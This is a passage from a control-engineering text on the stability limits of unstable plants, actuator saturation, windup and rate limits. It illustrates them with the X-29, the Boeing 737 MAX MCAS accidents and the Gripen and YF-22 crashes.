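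The same drawback appears in aircraft and missiles. In *What's New is What's Old*, Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy compared controllers of similar bandwidth on three model airframes. The peak sensitivity was 2.3 for the airframe with an unstable pole at 7.3 radians per second and 2.9 for the one with a pole at 12.9. The more unstable airframe also had the worst suppression of slow disturbances, and its gain margins were only 4 to 5 decibels. Keeping it stable had used up all the designer's freedom in choosing the controller.

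### The X-29 and the X-59

Stein's main example is the X-29, the unstable research aircraft from the first section. Several teams used modern automated methods to design controllers for it but could not meet the military specification. Stein says they argued for years about what each team was doing wrong, although a short calculation with Bode's integral would have shown that the task was marginal from the start.

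The calculation needs three numbers. The unstable pole p was 6 radians per second in the worst flight conditions, and the pilot needed good control up to a frequency Ω₁ of 3 radians per second. Stein based the third number, the available bandwidth Ωa, on the limits of the hardware. The sensors were good up to about 120 radians per second, the airflow around the control surfaces up to about 100, and the actuators up to about 70. But the fuselage began to bend at about 40, and the computers passed signals accurately only up to 30 or 40, so he took Ωa as 40.

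He then assumed the most favourable shape for the sensitivity. It rises in proportion to frequency up to Ω₁, stays at its peak M up to Ωa, and is 1 beyond that. Bode's integral becomes

Ω₁·(ln M − 1) + (Ωa − Ω₁)·ln M = πp

and solving for M gives

M = e^((πp + Ω₁)/Ωa) = e^((18.8 + 3)/40)

The result is about 1.73, and Stein gives the peak as about 1.75. A peak of this size guarantees a phase margin of only 33° or 34°. The actual margin can be higher, so Stein also worked out a realistic loop with nearly this shape. Its best phase margin was 35°, short of the required 45°. The X-29 flew only under a special exemption from the specification, and measurements in flight closely matched Stein's curve.

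By the same formula, a guaranteed margin of 45° requires a peak of at most 1.31. Meeting that limit with the X-29's hardware would have required an unstable pole of about 2.5 radians per second instead of 6. Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole. For the X-29, that would have meant a bandwidth of 60 radians per second, which would have given a peak of 1.44.

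Grauer rechecked these numbers because NASA faced a similar problem with the X-59, an aircraft built to make a quieter sonic boom. He agrees that 40 radians per second was about right for the X-29, but finds that Stein gave the wrong reasons. The fuselage began to bend at about 70 radians per second, and the computers were fast enough. The main limit was a slow part of the actuator's response, at about 20 radians per second, which the designers had partly offset in the control law. The available bandwidth therefore depends on the controller as well as the hardware, which makes it harder to know in advance than Stein suggested. The real aircraft also did worse than the ideal curve. In a detailed model of the X-29 at Mach 0.9, with a pole at 5.1 radians per second, the peak was 2.7, compared with 1.6 from Stein's formula.

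The X-59 is about half as unstable as the X-29, with a worst pole of about 3.1 radians per second. This advantage is partly offset because its structure begins to bend at about 33 radians per second, roughly half the X-29's figure. With an available bandwidth of 25 radians per second, the formula gives peaks between 1.5 and 2.2, depending on how fast the pilot needs the aircraft to respond. A trend line through 203 computed flight conditions gives a peak of about 2.65 for the same pole. Grauer still found the gain and phase margins acceptable when he checked them directly, partly because engineers had set lower requirements for this aircraft and its mission. He concludes that Stein's method gives useful insight but is too imprecise for control design.

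The calculation is still useful for judging a system early. It takes minutes, and a peak well above 2 is a reason to ask for a slower plant or faster hardware before anyone spends years tuning the controller. The finished loop still needs testing even if the peak is low.

### Looking for the cause in the record

When a system is oscillating, the easiest clue to check is the period of the swings. A loop tends to oscillate near the frequency at which its signal returns half a cycle late, so an engineer who knows the lags can predict the period. For a tank level or another plant that behaves like the first delayed loop, the period is about four times the delay. If the level swings every eight minutes and the loop delay is two minutes, the feedback is a likely cause. Swings that match the rotation of a pump or the change of shifts probably come from outside the loop.

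The oscillation often settles at a constant size instead of growing, because real plants are not exactly linear. *Implementable state feedback for two-gene regulatory networks* (2026) proves this for a model of two genes that regulate each other. Just past the critical delay, a steady oscillation appears at a frequency set by the loop, and it is smaller when the delay is closer to the critical value. A small, regular cycle can therefore be an early warning that a loop has become too slow, for example because a valve has started to stick or a network has become congested.

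Lowering the gain is a stronger test. In the delayed loop with τ = 2 seconds, halving the gain made the growing swings shrink and lengthened their period by about a quarter. Swings driven by a steady outside disturbance would keep the same period at any gain. Opening the loop is an even stronger test, because if the plant is stable on its own, an oscillation caused by the feedback then stops.

If the record includes the actuator's actual push as well as the deviation, an engineer can look for the source without touching the system. From dx/dt = a·x + u it follows that

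d(x²)/dt = 2a·x² + 2u·x

The first term is the plant's contribution to the size of the deviation and the second is the controller's. If u·x is positive on average over several swings, the controller is adding to the deviation. If it is negative, the controller is reducing the deviation, even if the system as a whole is getting worse. This form only works for a plant with one variable. For plants with more variables, the engineer needs a fitted model or a quantity that behaves like stored energy.

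All of these signs can mislead, most seriously when the plant is unstable. Suppose a = 0.5, the delay is one second and the gain is 1.5, slightly above the usable range. The plant oscillates with a period of 4.9 seconds and the swings double in size every 6.0 seconds, which looks like a typical case of too much feedback. In a sense it is, because lowering the gain to 1 makes the swings halve every 4.3 seconds. But if an operator switches the controller off because of the oscillation, the deviation doubles every 1.4 seconds. The average of u·x is negative throughout, which would have been a reason to leave the controller on.

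Lowering the gain can also make things worse when the feedback does cause the instability. The conditionally stable loop in the previous section oscillates at 15% of full strength but not at 50%. Grauer notes that unstable aircraft similarly have both an upper and a lower limit on gain. In his model of the X-29 at Mach 0.9, the loop becomes unstable if the gain rises by a factor of 1.8 or falls below 46% of its normal value.

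An improvement at lower gain does not prove that the loop was unstable, either. Engineers had tuned the SORCE solar observation satellite to a good gain margin of 7 to 8 decibels and a phase margin of 45°. Its pointing still suffered because the controller amplified noise from the star trackers. Ruth and colleagues report that halving the bandwidth made the pointing much better. On the NuSTAR X-ray telescope, the higher of two gains amplified a disturbance with a cycle of about ten seconds, and the engineers chose the lower gain. Both satellites had stable loops, and the feedback amplified oscillations that came from outside them.

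Delay in a feedback loop can also stabilize a system. *Delayed Feedback Control near Hopf Bifurcation* (2008) examines the van der Pol oscillator, a standard model of a system that oscillates on its own. Feedback that measures only position cannot stop the oscillation if it acts immediately, but it can with a suitable delay, because the late push then opposes the motion. If an engineer sped up that loop in the mistaken belief that delay was causing the instability, the oscillation would return.

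The record may also leave out part of the loop. An operator who corrects the plant by hand is a second controller with a delay of their own, and can cause an oscillation that the automatic controller's settings do not explain, as pilots sometimes do. Actuators at their speed limit add lag that calculations for small swings do not include. The safest first experiment is therefore to reduce the gain slightly, perhaps by 10%, while the operators make no manual corrections. If the swings start to die away, the team can keep reducing the gain in small steps, but it should open the loop only if it already knows that the plant is stable without feedback.

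## Working out how far limited actuators can bring a system back

Real actuators have limits, which most of the calculations so far have ignored. A valve can only open fully, a furnace has a maximum output, and the movable surfaces on an aircraft's tail have end stops. The largest push an actuator can give is its authority, U. In the model dx/dt = a·x + u, an actuator with an authority of 2 can move a plant resting at its operating point at up to 2 units per second.

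Actuator limits protect people when the plant is stable, because even a faulty controller can push it only a limited distance. If the plant is unstable, the same limits mean that once it has moved too far, no controller can bring it back.

### A stable plant under a runaway controller

Let b be the decay rate of a stable plant, so that its growth rate is −b. Suppose the controller fails and pushes outwards with its full authority U_c:

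dx/dt = −b·x + U_c

The plant pulls back at a speed of b·x, which increases with the deviation. At x = U_c/b the pull equals the push, and the deviation stops growing. Starting from the operating point, it follows

x(t) = (U_c/b)·(1 − e^(−b·t))

With b = 0.5 and U_c = 1, the deviation reaches 1 after 1.39 seconds and 1.5 after 2.77 seconds, and it never exceeds 2. A controller that changes direction erratically cannot push the deviation past 2 either, because it never pushes harder than U_c.

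For example, suppose a furnace can keep a house at most 30°F warmer than the air outside. If its valve sticks open on a 50°F day, the house heats to 80°F and no further. A furnace three times as powerful would heat it to 140°F. The limit therefore protects people only if U_c/b is smaller than the distance to the nearest hazard.

The formula also assumes that the plant pulls back harder the further it moves. The plant dx/dt = −0.5·x + x³ from an earlier section does this only near its operating point. For a controller with an authority of 0.2, the formula gives a largest deviation of 0.4. But this plant never pulls back faster than 0.136, so the controller pushes it past 0.71, beyond which it keeps moving away even without the controller. An engineer has to check the pull at every deviation up to the limit the formula gives.

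A plant with a growth rate of zero, such as the overfilling tank from earlier, has no such limit, because nothing pulls it back.

### The point of no return

For an unstable plant, suppose the deviation is positive and the actuator pushes it back with full authority:

dx/dt = a·x − U

The deviation x shrinks only if a·x is less than the actuator's limit U, so only deviations below U/a are recoverable. At exactly U/a, the actuator can hold the plant still but not bring it back. Beyond that, the deviation grows whatever the controller does. The states from which the actuator can still bring the plant back form the plant's recoverable region.

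From a starting deviation x(0) inside the region, a full push brings the plant back to its operating point after

t = (1/a)·ln[U / (U − a·x(0))]

For the unstable plant with a = 0.5 and an authority of 2, the limit is 4 units.

| Starting deviation | Result of a full push back |
|---|---|
| 1 | returns to zero in 0.6 s |
| 2 | returns to zero in 1.4 s |
| 3 | returns to zero in 2.8 s |
| 3.9 | returns to zero in 7.4 s |
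| 4 | stays at 4 |
| 4.1 | reaches 8 in 7.4 s |

The plant at first behaves much the same just inside the limit as just outside it. After two seconds of full push, a deviation of 3.9 has shrunk only to 3.73, and a deviation of 4.1 has grown only to 4.27. An operator who sees the plant barely moving under full push may think it is under control when the actuator can no longer bring it back.

A steady outward disturbance d also reduces the actuator input available for recovery from U to U − d, so the limit falls to (U − d)/a. With d = 0.5, it falls from 4 to 3. Skogestad and colleagues warn that stabilization may be impossible if noise or disturbances require a larger input than the actuators can give.

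### Several variables

For plants with any number of variables, the same limit explains Stein's third fact, that a loop with an unstable component is only locally stable. An unstable plant has at least one direction in which deviations grow. The actuators can push back only so hard along that direction, so a large enough deviation keeps growing even when they push as hard as they can. The same is true if the limit is on how fast an actuator can move.

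In the earlier model of a broom standing on its handle, with tilt x₁ and tilting speed x₂, adding a push u to the second equation gives

dx₁/dt = x₂
dx₂/dt = x₁ + u

Adding the two equations shows that z = x₁ + x₂ follows dz/dt = z + u, so the broom is recoverable only while z lies between −U and U. A broom with a tilt of 0.8U can be saved if it is at rest, but not if it is falling at a speed of 0.3U, because z is then 1.1U. A broom with a tilt of 1.5U can be saved if it is already swinging back at a speed of 0.8U. An alarm that measured only tilt would rank the last two cases in the wrong order.

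Sussmann, Sontag and Yang showed in *A General Result on the Stabilization of Linear Systems Using Bounded Controls* (1994) that a controller with limited authority can bring a linear plant back from every state exactly when no growth rate is positive and the actuators can influence every motion that does not die away by itself. If some growth rates are positive, only the unstable motions limit the set of states from which the plant can recover. Hu and Lin's *Control Systems with Actuator Saturation* (2001) describes how to calculate the boundary of this set and design controllers that bring the plant back from nearly all of it.

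An ordinary controller can fall well short of that boundary. Glattfelder and Schaufelberger (2005), in *Antiwindup and Override Control for Exponentially Unstable Systems with Actuator Constraints*, simulated a pendulum balanced upright on a slider, whose tilt doubled every 0.14 seconds without control. The actuator's limit was 1, but a standard controller lost control of the pendulum when a sudden sideways load exceeded 0.575. The controller's speed-control commands were so large that they kept the actuator at its limit, where it could no longer respond to the tilt. When they capped those commands just below the limit, the system withstood loads of up to 0.90 with the same actuator. The "override" in their term "override control" is a selector inside the controller, not a means of stopping it.

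Because stability is local, Stein concludes that engineers should limit the commands operators can give and check that the worst expected disturbance cannot push the plant out of its recoverable region.

His most extreme example is the Chernobyl reactor. It was stable at its normal thermal power of 3,200 megawatts but unstable at low power, where extra steam strengthened the reaction and produced still more steam. On the night of the accident in 1986, the operators were running it at 200 megawatts, although the permitted minimum was 700. They had withdrawn all but six to eight control rods, while the rules required at least 30 in the reactor, and had disabled automatic shutdown circuits. When the steam increased during a test, the power controller inserted all three available banks of rods at full speed. Stein calls this "too little control authority, applied too slowly." From the final surge,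 he estimates that the power grew at a rate of 1.5 to 2 per second, doubling in less than half a second. He acknowledges that this is a simplified reading of the accident. He believes the shutdown circuits would have saved the plant if the operators had left them on.

### Opposing a controller that is still running

Now suppose that the controller of an unstable plant is pushing outwards with authority U_c and nobody can cut it out. An override with authority U_o pushes back:

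dx/dt = a·x + U_c − U_o

The override uses part of its authority to cancel the controller, leaving only U_o − U_c to move the plant. The limit of the recoverable region therefore falls from U_o/a to (U_o − U_c)/a. For a = 0.5 and U_c = 1, the limits are as follows.

| Override's authority U_o | Limit after cutting the controller out | Limit while opposing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | none |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1 |
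| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 |

With an override of authority 2, the plant is recoverable from deviations of up to 4 after the controller is cut out, but only up to 2 while the controller is still pushing against the override. If the two have equal authority, the recoverable region disappears, because their inputs cancel and any deviation grows on its own. If the controller is stronger, it can drive the plant away even from its operating point.

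Opposing the controller is more promising on a stable plant. With b = 0.5 and U_c = 1, an override with an authority of 0.5 reduces the largest possible deviation from 2 to 1. If the growth rate is zero, the override has to be stronger than the controller, but it can then bring the plant back from any deviation.

These results lead to three design rules. The first is to cap the controller's authority. A cap also limits what a sound controller can correct. With U_c = 1, the controller can recover the unstable plant only from deviations below 2. The cap therefore has to leave enough authority for the disturbances the controller is meant to correct, and a very unstable plant may require a great deal.

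The override should also have more authority than the controller, by a margin that depends on the plant. To recover from a deviation X while the controller is still pushing the other way, the override needs authority greater than U_c + a·X. In the example, if the deviation may reach 3 before the override acts, the override needs more than 2.5. Any delay increases X and therefore the authority required.

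Finally, cutting out a harmful controller is better than opposing it. Doing so extends the recoverable region by U_c/a, here 2 units, which is as much as increasing the override's authority by U_c would. But if the controller and the override are both pushing inwards, cutting out the controller reduces the limit from (U_o + U_c)/a, or 6 units, to 4. A cut-out also helps little if it disables the override's actuator or leaves the controller's last push in place.

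### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

Both of these problems arose in the Boeing 737 MAX. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, an automatic function repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Most of the details come from the final *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's accident investigators, KNKT, and from *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

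The function was called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The aircraft's new engines tended to raise the nose when the wing met the air at a steep angle, known as a high angle of attack. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots also use the stabilizer to trim the aircraft, so that it flies steadily without constant force on the control column. The column moves the elevators, another pair of surfaces at the tail.

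A rough model of the pitch control needs two equations:

ds/dt = v
dx/dt = −b·x + s + u_e

Here x is the deviation from level flight, positive with the nose down, s is the push from the stabilizer, and u_e is the push from the elevators. The speed at which the electric motor trims the stabilizer is v, whether MCAS or the pilots command it. The stabilizer stays where the motor leaves it, so its push accumulates.

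The limit on MCAS in the Boeing 737 MAX was misleading because it applied only to a single activation. According to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), the original design could move the stabilizer by 0.6 degrees. AirInsight gives the limit as 2.5 degrees after Boeing extended the function to lower speeds. If the pilots used their trim switches and the sensor still showed a high angle of attack, MCAS started again after five seconds. Two full activations without any correction could move the stabilizer 5 degrees, enough to take the trim indicator from 5 units to zero, the full nose-down stop. Repeated activations could therefore use all of the stabilizer's remaining travel.

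The elevators could not match that. The NTSB reports that Boeing assumed in its hazard assessment that pilots could return to level flight with the column alone or with the stabilizer trim. In simulator sessions after the Lion Air accident, KNKT and the other investigators found that holding the aircraft level took significant force after one activation. After two full activations with no trim correction, one participant described the column as "too heavy". Both the pilot's strength and the elevators limited the override's authority.

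On other 737 models, pulling the column back interrupts any electric trim that is moving the nose down, including automatic trim. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing also suspended this older safeguard whenever MCAS was active.

The pilots could still stop or reverse MCAS at any time with their electric trim switches. With the flaps up, however, the switches moved the stabilizer more slowly than MCAS did, so undoing an activation took longer than the activation itself. After the Lion Air pilots retracted the flaps for the last time, the recorder registered at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up commands from the pilots. For most of that time, the pilots' corrections brought the trim indicator back above 5 units. About a minute before the end, the captain asked the first officer to take over. In that last minute, the nose-up commands were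 shorter than the nose-down ones, and the indicator fell almost to zero.

The same aircraft had flown with the same fault the day before and landed safely. After several activations, that crew moved two cut-out switches that disconnect the electric trim motor. When the captain switched the motor back on, the nose dropped again, so he switched it off again. The crew then flew to Jakarta, trimming by hand with a wheel beside the seats. This is what the simple model predicts for a stable plant with a harmful controller. But the captain did not report the runaway trim or his use of the switches, and the next crew could not learn from the aircraft's log that the cut-out had solved the problem.

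The Ethiopian crew also appear to have used the switches, but when they did, too much nose-down trim remained. The NTSB notes that they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. In the model, the cut-out set v to zero but left s unchanged. The switches disconnected the motor from both the automatic system and the pilots' electric trim controls, so the pilots could move the stabilizer only with the hand wheel. The force needed to turn the wheel rises with airspeed, and pulling on the column can add to the load on the stabilizer. According to the Ethiopian investigators' 2019 preliminary report, the first officer tried the manual trim and said it was not working.

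About 32 seconds before impact, two brief nose-up commands moved the stabilizer, which suggests that the switches were no longer in the cut-out position. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crew may have reconnected the motor because they needed a stronger actuator than the wheel, though the recorded data cannot confirm this. A switch that disconnected only MCAS would have let them keep using the electric trim.

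### Where the model fits, and what the designers assumed about pilots

The model fits the conflict between MCAS and the pilots well. MCAS could accumulate more authority than the pilots had in the column, and the cut-out worked best when the crew used it with the aircraft close to trim. But the formula (U_o − U_c)/a does not give the point of no return on these flights, because a 737 MAX with MCAS cut out is not an unstable plant like the one in the model. The limit for a stable plant applies instead, and it gave no protection because full nose-down trim leads to a steep dive, and the aircraft hits the ground before it can settle.

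The model also treats the override's authority as fixed and immediately available. Boeing made a similar assumption about pilots. According to the NTSB, Boeing assumed, in line with guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted trim movement, immediately trim away the extra force on the column, and follow memorised procedures if needed. On this basis, Boeing rated the failure "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". AirInsight notes that this rating did not require the more rigorous failure analyses needed for the two higher categories.

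Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but the tests reproduced only the stabilizer's movement, not the sensor fault. In flight, the false reading also made the captain's column vibrate to warn of a stall and triggered alerts about conflicting airspeeds and altitudes. The Lion Air captain asked for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed. The first officer took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to find the page in the checklist. That procedure was separate from the one for runaway trim, which includes the cut-out switches.

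NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that neither crew responded as Boeing and the FAA had expected. According to The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019), KNKT also concluded that these assumptions were incorrect, though consistent with industry guidelines.

Investigators disagree about how much the Ethiopian crew contributed to the crash. The Ethiopian final report, as summarised in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, names repeated MCAS inputs as the probable cause. The NTSB contested that report. France's BEA (2023) agreed about the role of MCAS but wanted more analysis of the crew's performance, especially before MCAS activated. Even if the crew made mistakes, a designer cannot include a pilot's full authority in U_o unless ordinary crews can use it amid the alarms set off by the same fault.

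According to Boeing, the redesigned MCAS turns on only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree, and it activates only once in response to a false reading, which keeps its push from accumulating. The total push is also limited to less than the elevators can counteract, so the pilots can override it with the control column.

Requiring the two sensors to agree works because the aircraft can fly without MCAS, so the system can stay off when the sensors disagree. A controller that has to keep running would need at least a third sensor to outvote a faulty one.

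## Recognising oscillation and windup when actuators reach their limits

Actuator limits can cause trouble even when the plant is well inside its recoverable region. An actuator is saturated when it is pushing as hard as it can, and rate-limited when it is moving as fast as it can. In both cases, the actual push differs from the controller's command. Saturation can leave a controller pushing long after the need has passed. A rate limit adds lag, which can make a stable loop oscillate within seconds.

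### Integral windup

Many controllers add up past errors so that a steady disturbance doesn't leave a permanent offset. Take a tank from which people draw 5 litres a minute, with an inlet valve that can supply between 0 and 10. The controller's command to the valve, in litres a minute, is

c = 5 + 0.25·e + 0.05·S

where e is the shortfall below the target in litres and S is the running total of the shortfall over time, in litre-minutes. At time zero, an operator raises the target by 40 litres.

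| Time (min) | Shortfall (litres) | Running total's share of the command | Command (litres/min) | Actual inflow (litres/min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 6 | 16 | 10 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| 10 | −10 | 7.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 13.7 | −18 | 4.6 | 5 | 5 |
| 25.4 | 0 | −1.0 | 4 | 4 |

The valve is fully open from the start, so the tank gains 5 litres a minute however large the command becomes. The running total keeps growing because the level is still below the target. When the level reaches the target after eight minutes, the total alone adds 8 litres a minute to the command, and the valve stays fully open for another two minutes. The total falls only while the level is above the target, so the level overshoots and peaks 18 litres too high. A tank with 15 litres of room above the target would overflow, even with every component working as designed.

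Engineers call this integral windup. It causes only part of the overshoot, since the same controller with an unlimited valve would still overshoot by 11 litres.

One remedy, conditional integration, stops adding to the total while the valve is saturated and the error would push the command further out of range. In the tank, this cuts the overshoot to 5.4 litres. It also slows the response, because the valve starts to close earlier, and the level first reaches the target after 9.3 minutes instead of 8. The rule must still let the total fall while the valve is saturated, or a total that is already too large can hold the valve open.

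Another remedy, back-calculation, reduces the total in proportion to the part of the command that the valve can't deliver. If I is the total's share of the command and u is the actual inflow,

dI/dt = 0.05·e − (c − u)/T

With T = 2 minutes, the overshoot is 6.3 litres and the level reaches the target after 8.8 minutes. This method needs a measurement or a good model of the actual inflow, and T is one more setting to tune. If T is very short, a brief spike of sensor noise can erase a total that the controller needs.

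Neither remedy is enough for an unstable plant, because saturation also interrupts the feedback that stabilises it. In their simulated pendulum, Glattfelder and Schaufelberger found that back-calculation raised the largest setpoint change the loop could tolerate only from 0.719 to 0.734. The structure that kept the actuator just below its limit tolerated a change of 2.0.

Windup can also build up in a standby controller, whose output does not reach the plant at all.

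### Why a rate limit takes effect so suddenly

A sinusoidal command with amplitude A and angular frequency ω has a top speed of Aω, so an actuator with a rate limit R can follow it only while Aω is no larger than R. For example, if the command to an aircraft's control surface swings 20° each way and the surface can move at up to 60° per second, limiting begins at 3 radians per second, or one full cycle every 2.1 seconds.

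At 6 radians per second, the command's top speed is twice the limit. The surface moves at full speed all the time, and its position traces a triangle instead of a smooth wave. The triangle's height is πR/(2ω), or 15.7°, because that is how far the surface can travel in a quarter of a cycle. It keeps moving the same way until the command, already on its way back, meets it. The lag φ therefore follows from

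A·cos φ = πR/(2ω)

which gives 38°. A loop with the usual phase margin of 45° would have only 7° left at that frequency. (The formula applies once the command's top speed exceeds about 1.9 times the limit.)

| Amplitude of the command at 6 radians per second | Its top speed | Lag added by the rate limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 30°/s | none |
| 10° | 60°/s | none |
| 15° | 90°/s | 16° |
| 20° | 120°/s | 38° |
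| 25° | 150°/s | 51° |
| 30° | 180°/s | 58° |

Tests of this surface with swings of up to 10° would show no sign of the problem, but doubling the swings would use up most of the margin.

*Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* (National Academies Press) describes an oscillation that surprised the testers of an F-14 fighter. A backup control module had cut the top speed of the tail surfaces from 35° to 10° per second, and the team wanted to know whether the aircraft could still refuel in flight. They approached the tanker in careful steps, and the aircraft handled well to within about 5 feet of the refuelling basket. On contact it began to oscillate in pitch, and before the probe came free, the aircraft was above the tanker's tail and banked at 90°. In a similar event on a later flight, instruments showed that the pilot's stick movements tripled in size in the last seconds, when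 he stopped following the tanker and aimed at the basket.

The added lag does not always make the loop unstable. A rate limit also weakens the signal. With the 20° command above, the main component of the surface's movement is only 64% of the command. In a simple loop around a stable plant, this slows the response, which reduces the harm from other delays. In the chapter's example, which uses a simple model of a pilot, the loop became unstable only if its phase margin was already below 20°. But a person who gets a weak, late response often pushes harder, which restores the gain and increases the lag.

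With an unstable plant, the weaker signal can be as dangerous as turning the controller down. A slow actuator also shrinks the recoverable region. In the earlier example with a = 0.5 and an authority of 2, an actuator that takes two seconds to build up from zero to full push lowers the region's limit from 4 to 2.5.

Stein treats a rate limit as a loss of available bandwidth for large signals. Designers can therefore allow for it by assuming a lower bandwidth from the start, but the loop will then suppress disturbances less well.

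### Pilot-induced oscillation and the Gripen accidents

In a pilot-induced oscillation, the pilot is the controller whose late corrections keep the swings going. The lag usually comes from the aircraft, although the name suggests that the pilot is to blame. Sweden's accident investigators write in *Rapport ML 1993:3* (Statens haverikommission, 1993) that the person becomes merely a machine element in the loop and cannot stop the oscillation by an effort of will. The pilot can, however, let go of the stick.

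The report concerns the second of two crashes of the JAS 39 Gripen, an unstable Swedish fighter. The first prototype had crashed while landing in gusty wind on 2 February 1989. Stein, relying only on press reports, attributed that crash to control laws that became unstable when the control surfaces reached their rate limits. Engineers redesigned the control laws, and American experts later called the aircraft's landing behaviour excellent.

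On 8 August 1993, the same pilot flew the first production Gripen at a festival in central Stockholm. He was in a slow left turn at an average angle of attack of 21.7°, above the display limit of 20°. An automatic trim function switches off above 20°, so he had to hold the stick 2° to the right to keep the turn steady. To level the wings, he moved the stick about as far as he had in practice that morning, but because it started 2° to the right, it reached its stop.

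The aircraft rolled faster than the pilot expected and went about 20° past level. He corrected to the left and pushed the nose down, and the control surfaces reached their maximum speed. According to the National Academies Press chapter, the delay between the stick and the aircraft's pitch response grew from less than 0.1 seconds to around 0.8. When he pulled the stick back, the stabilising control law, which was also acting late, moved the surfaces in the same direction. The nose shot up, and even full forward stick could not bring it down.

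All this took about 2.5 seconds. The pilot ejected unhurt, and the aircraft fell on the island of Långholmen. About 15 people reported injuries, and one woman spent about three weeks in hospital with burns.

Statens haverikommission concluded that the control system let the pilot command more movement than the surfaces could deliver. This is especially dangerous on an unstable aircraft because the pilot and the stabilising control law share the same surfaces. If the pilot's commands already require the surfaces to move at full speed, the control law can't use them to keep the aircraft stable.

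Saab, the manufacturer, had already seen the problem in simulation, when a test engineer made the aircraft lose control with a few full movements of the stick. A test pilot reproduced the result, though less easily, and judged the margins sufficient. The engineer's report was then closed with the "No action" box ticked. Reviewers had argued that such movements were not a good measure of how the aircraft behaved under a pilot's active control. The investigators found it reasonable to assume that pilots do not fly that way, but thought the engineer's result should have led to a deeper analysis.

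In Saab's simulations, pilots struggled to keep control once the aircraft's control surfaces spent more than about 2% of a task at their rate limit. Engineers had studied the problem thoroughly for landing, when the first aircraft crashed, but not for the rest of the flight range. Pilots also moved the stick more gently in simulators than in flight. On the investigators' measure of stick activity, one test pilot scored 24 when landing the real aircraft and 7 in the simulator.

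The air force and Saab grounded all Gripens after the crash. The American experts thought fairly simple software changes would solve the problem, and advised considering a better control stick. The investigators recommended a deeper analysis of the whole control system and more test flights that resembled operational flying. A parliamentary commission concluded that the government should have told parliament more clearly about the control-system problems before the 1989 crash (FV-Nytt, 1994).

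### The YF-22 accident

The YF-22, a prototype of the American F-22 fighter, crashed on 25 April 1992 although nothing on the aircraft had failed. The pilot had made a low pass over the runway at Edwards Air Force Base and was climbing away. The test team had left on the nozzles that direct the engines' thrust up or down. Test procedures required crews to switch these nozzles off at low altitude and low speed, where designers had not analysed the control laws for using them.

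When the pilot raised the landing gear, the control system automatically became much more sensitive to the stick. Small stick movements could bring the tail surfaces close to their maximum rate of 60° per second. The aircraft pitched up and down four or five times at a height of about 40 feet and hit the runway. The pilot escaped, but the aircraft was a total loss.

Dornheim (1992) reported in *Report Pinpoints Factors Leading to YF-22 Crash* that Air Force investigators considered this flight condition very prone to pilot-induced oscillation. But the review team failed to reproduce the oscillation with pilots in a simulator. The only barrier against this condition was a written procedure, which relied on the team's memory, whereas an interlock could have switched the nozzles off automatically at low altitude.

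A later F/A-22 had a similar problem in September 2004, when it flew through another aircraft's wake. According to FlightGlobal's *Wake turbulence led to overstressing and $3.6 million-worth of damage to airframe*, the aircraft's pitch oscillation grew while the tail surfaces moved at their maximum rate, although the pilot's inputs were appropriate for the motion he felt. The aircraft landed safely, and the U.S. Air Force blamed the flight control system in *Flight control deficiency causes Raptor damage* (2005).

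Repairs to two other aircraft show what designers can change. After a C-17 transport oscillated in roll on a test flight in 1993, engineers lowered the gain, removed unnecessary filters that added lag, and reduced the demand on the ailerons, which had reached their rate limit. A Boeing 777 oscillated in pitch after a test landing in 1994, partly because of an effect close to windup, in which a running total in the control law delayed the response when the pilot reversed a large column movement. Engineers removed that delay and reduced the gain on the running total from 8 to 3 at touchdown.

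### When letting go is the right intervention

In a pilot-induced oscillation, the person who would normally override the automatic controller is part of the unstable loop. Releasing the stick opens that loop by removing the pilot, and leaves the automatic stabilisation running. Test pilots rate these oscillations on a six-point scale, and the two worst grades mean the pilot had to let go of the stick to regain control.

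A pilot can also leave the control loop by accident. The pilot of a Tornado, a European strike aircraft, became trapped in a combined pitch and roll oscillation close to the ground. Searching a panel for a switch took him out of the loop.

Letting go of the stick works only if the aircraft is stable without the pilot and has enough height. Australian Aviation's *Controls Caused Gripen Crash* reported an unattributed belief that the 1993 accident would probably not have happened if the pilot had released the stick or moved it more gently. This is plausible for the first second or so, when the control surfaces could have used more of their limited speed to stabilise the aircraft if the pilot had let go. Once the aircraft had stalled, it was too low to recover. Near the ground, a pilot may also be unable to stop steering. During the C-17's oscillation, about 15 feet up, the co-pilot moved his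 controls against the pilot's for two cycles, and the crew regained control.

Designers can also keep the pilot's commands from using up the actuators' capacity. France's defence procurement agency told the Swedish investigators that stabilisation must always have enough authority, even if the control system ignores the pilot's commands in some situations. For the Rafale fighter, engineers replayed recorded stick movements across the full range of flight conditions and looked for every case where the aircraft came near a physical limit. They then restricted the commands in software, accepting some loss of performance.

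### Warning signs in recorded data

The record can reveal these problems early if it includes the command and the actuator's actual position.

| Sign in the record | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The actuator stays at its limit while the measurement passes the target | Windup |
| The actuator moves in straight lines, equally steep in both directions | A rate limit |
| The gap between command and position widens from swing to swing | Growing lag from an actuator limit |
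| Larger swings take longer than smaller ones | Lag that depends on the size of the command |
| An operator's inputs grow, reverse in time with the swings and reach the stops | A person in the unstable loop |

The YF-22's tail surfaces show the second sign. At their maximum speed of 60° per second, they would take 1.3 seconds to move from +20° to −20° and back. Each cycle of the recorded oscillation took about 1.5 seconds, so the surfaces must have been moving at nearly full speed almost all the time.

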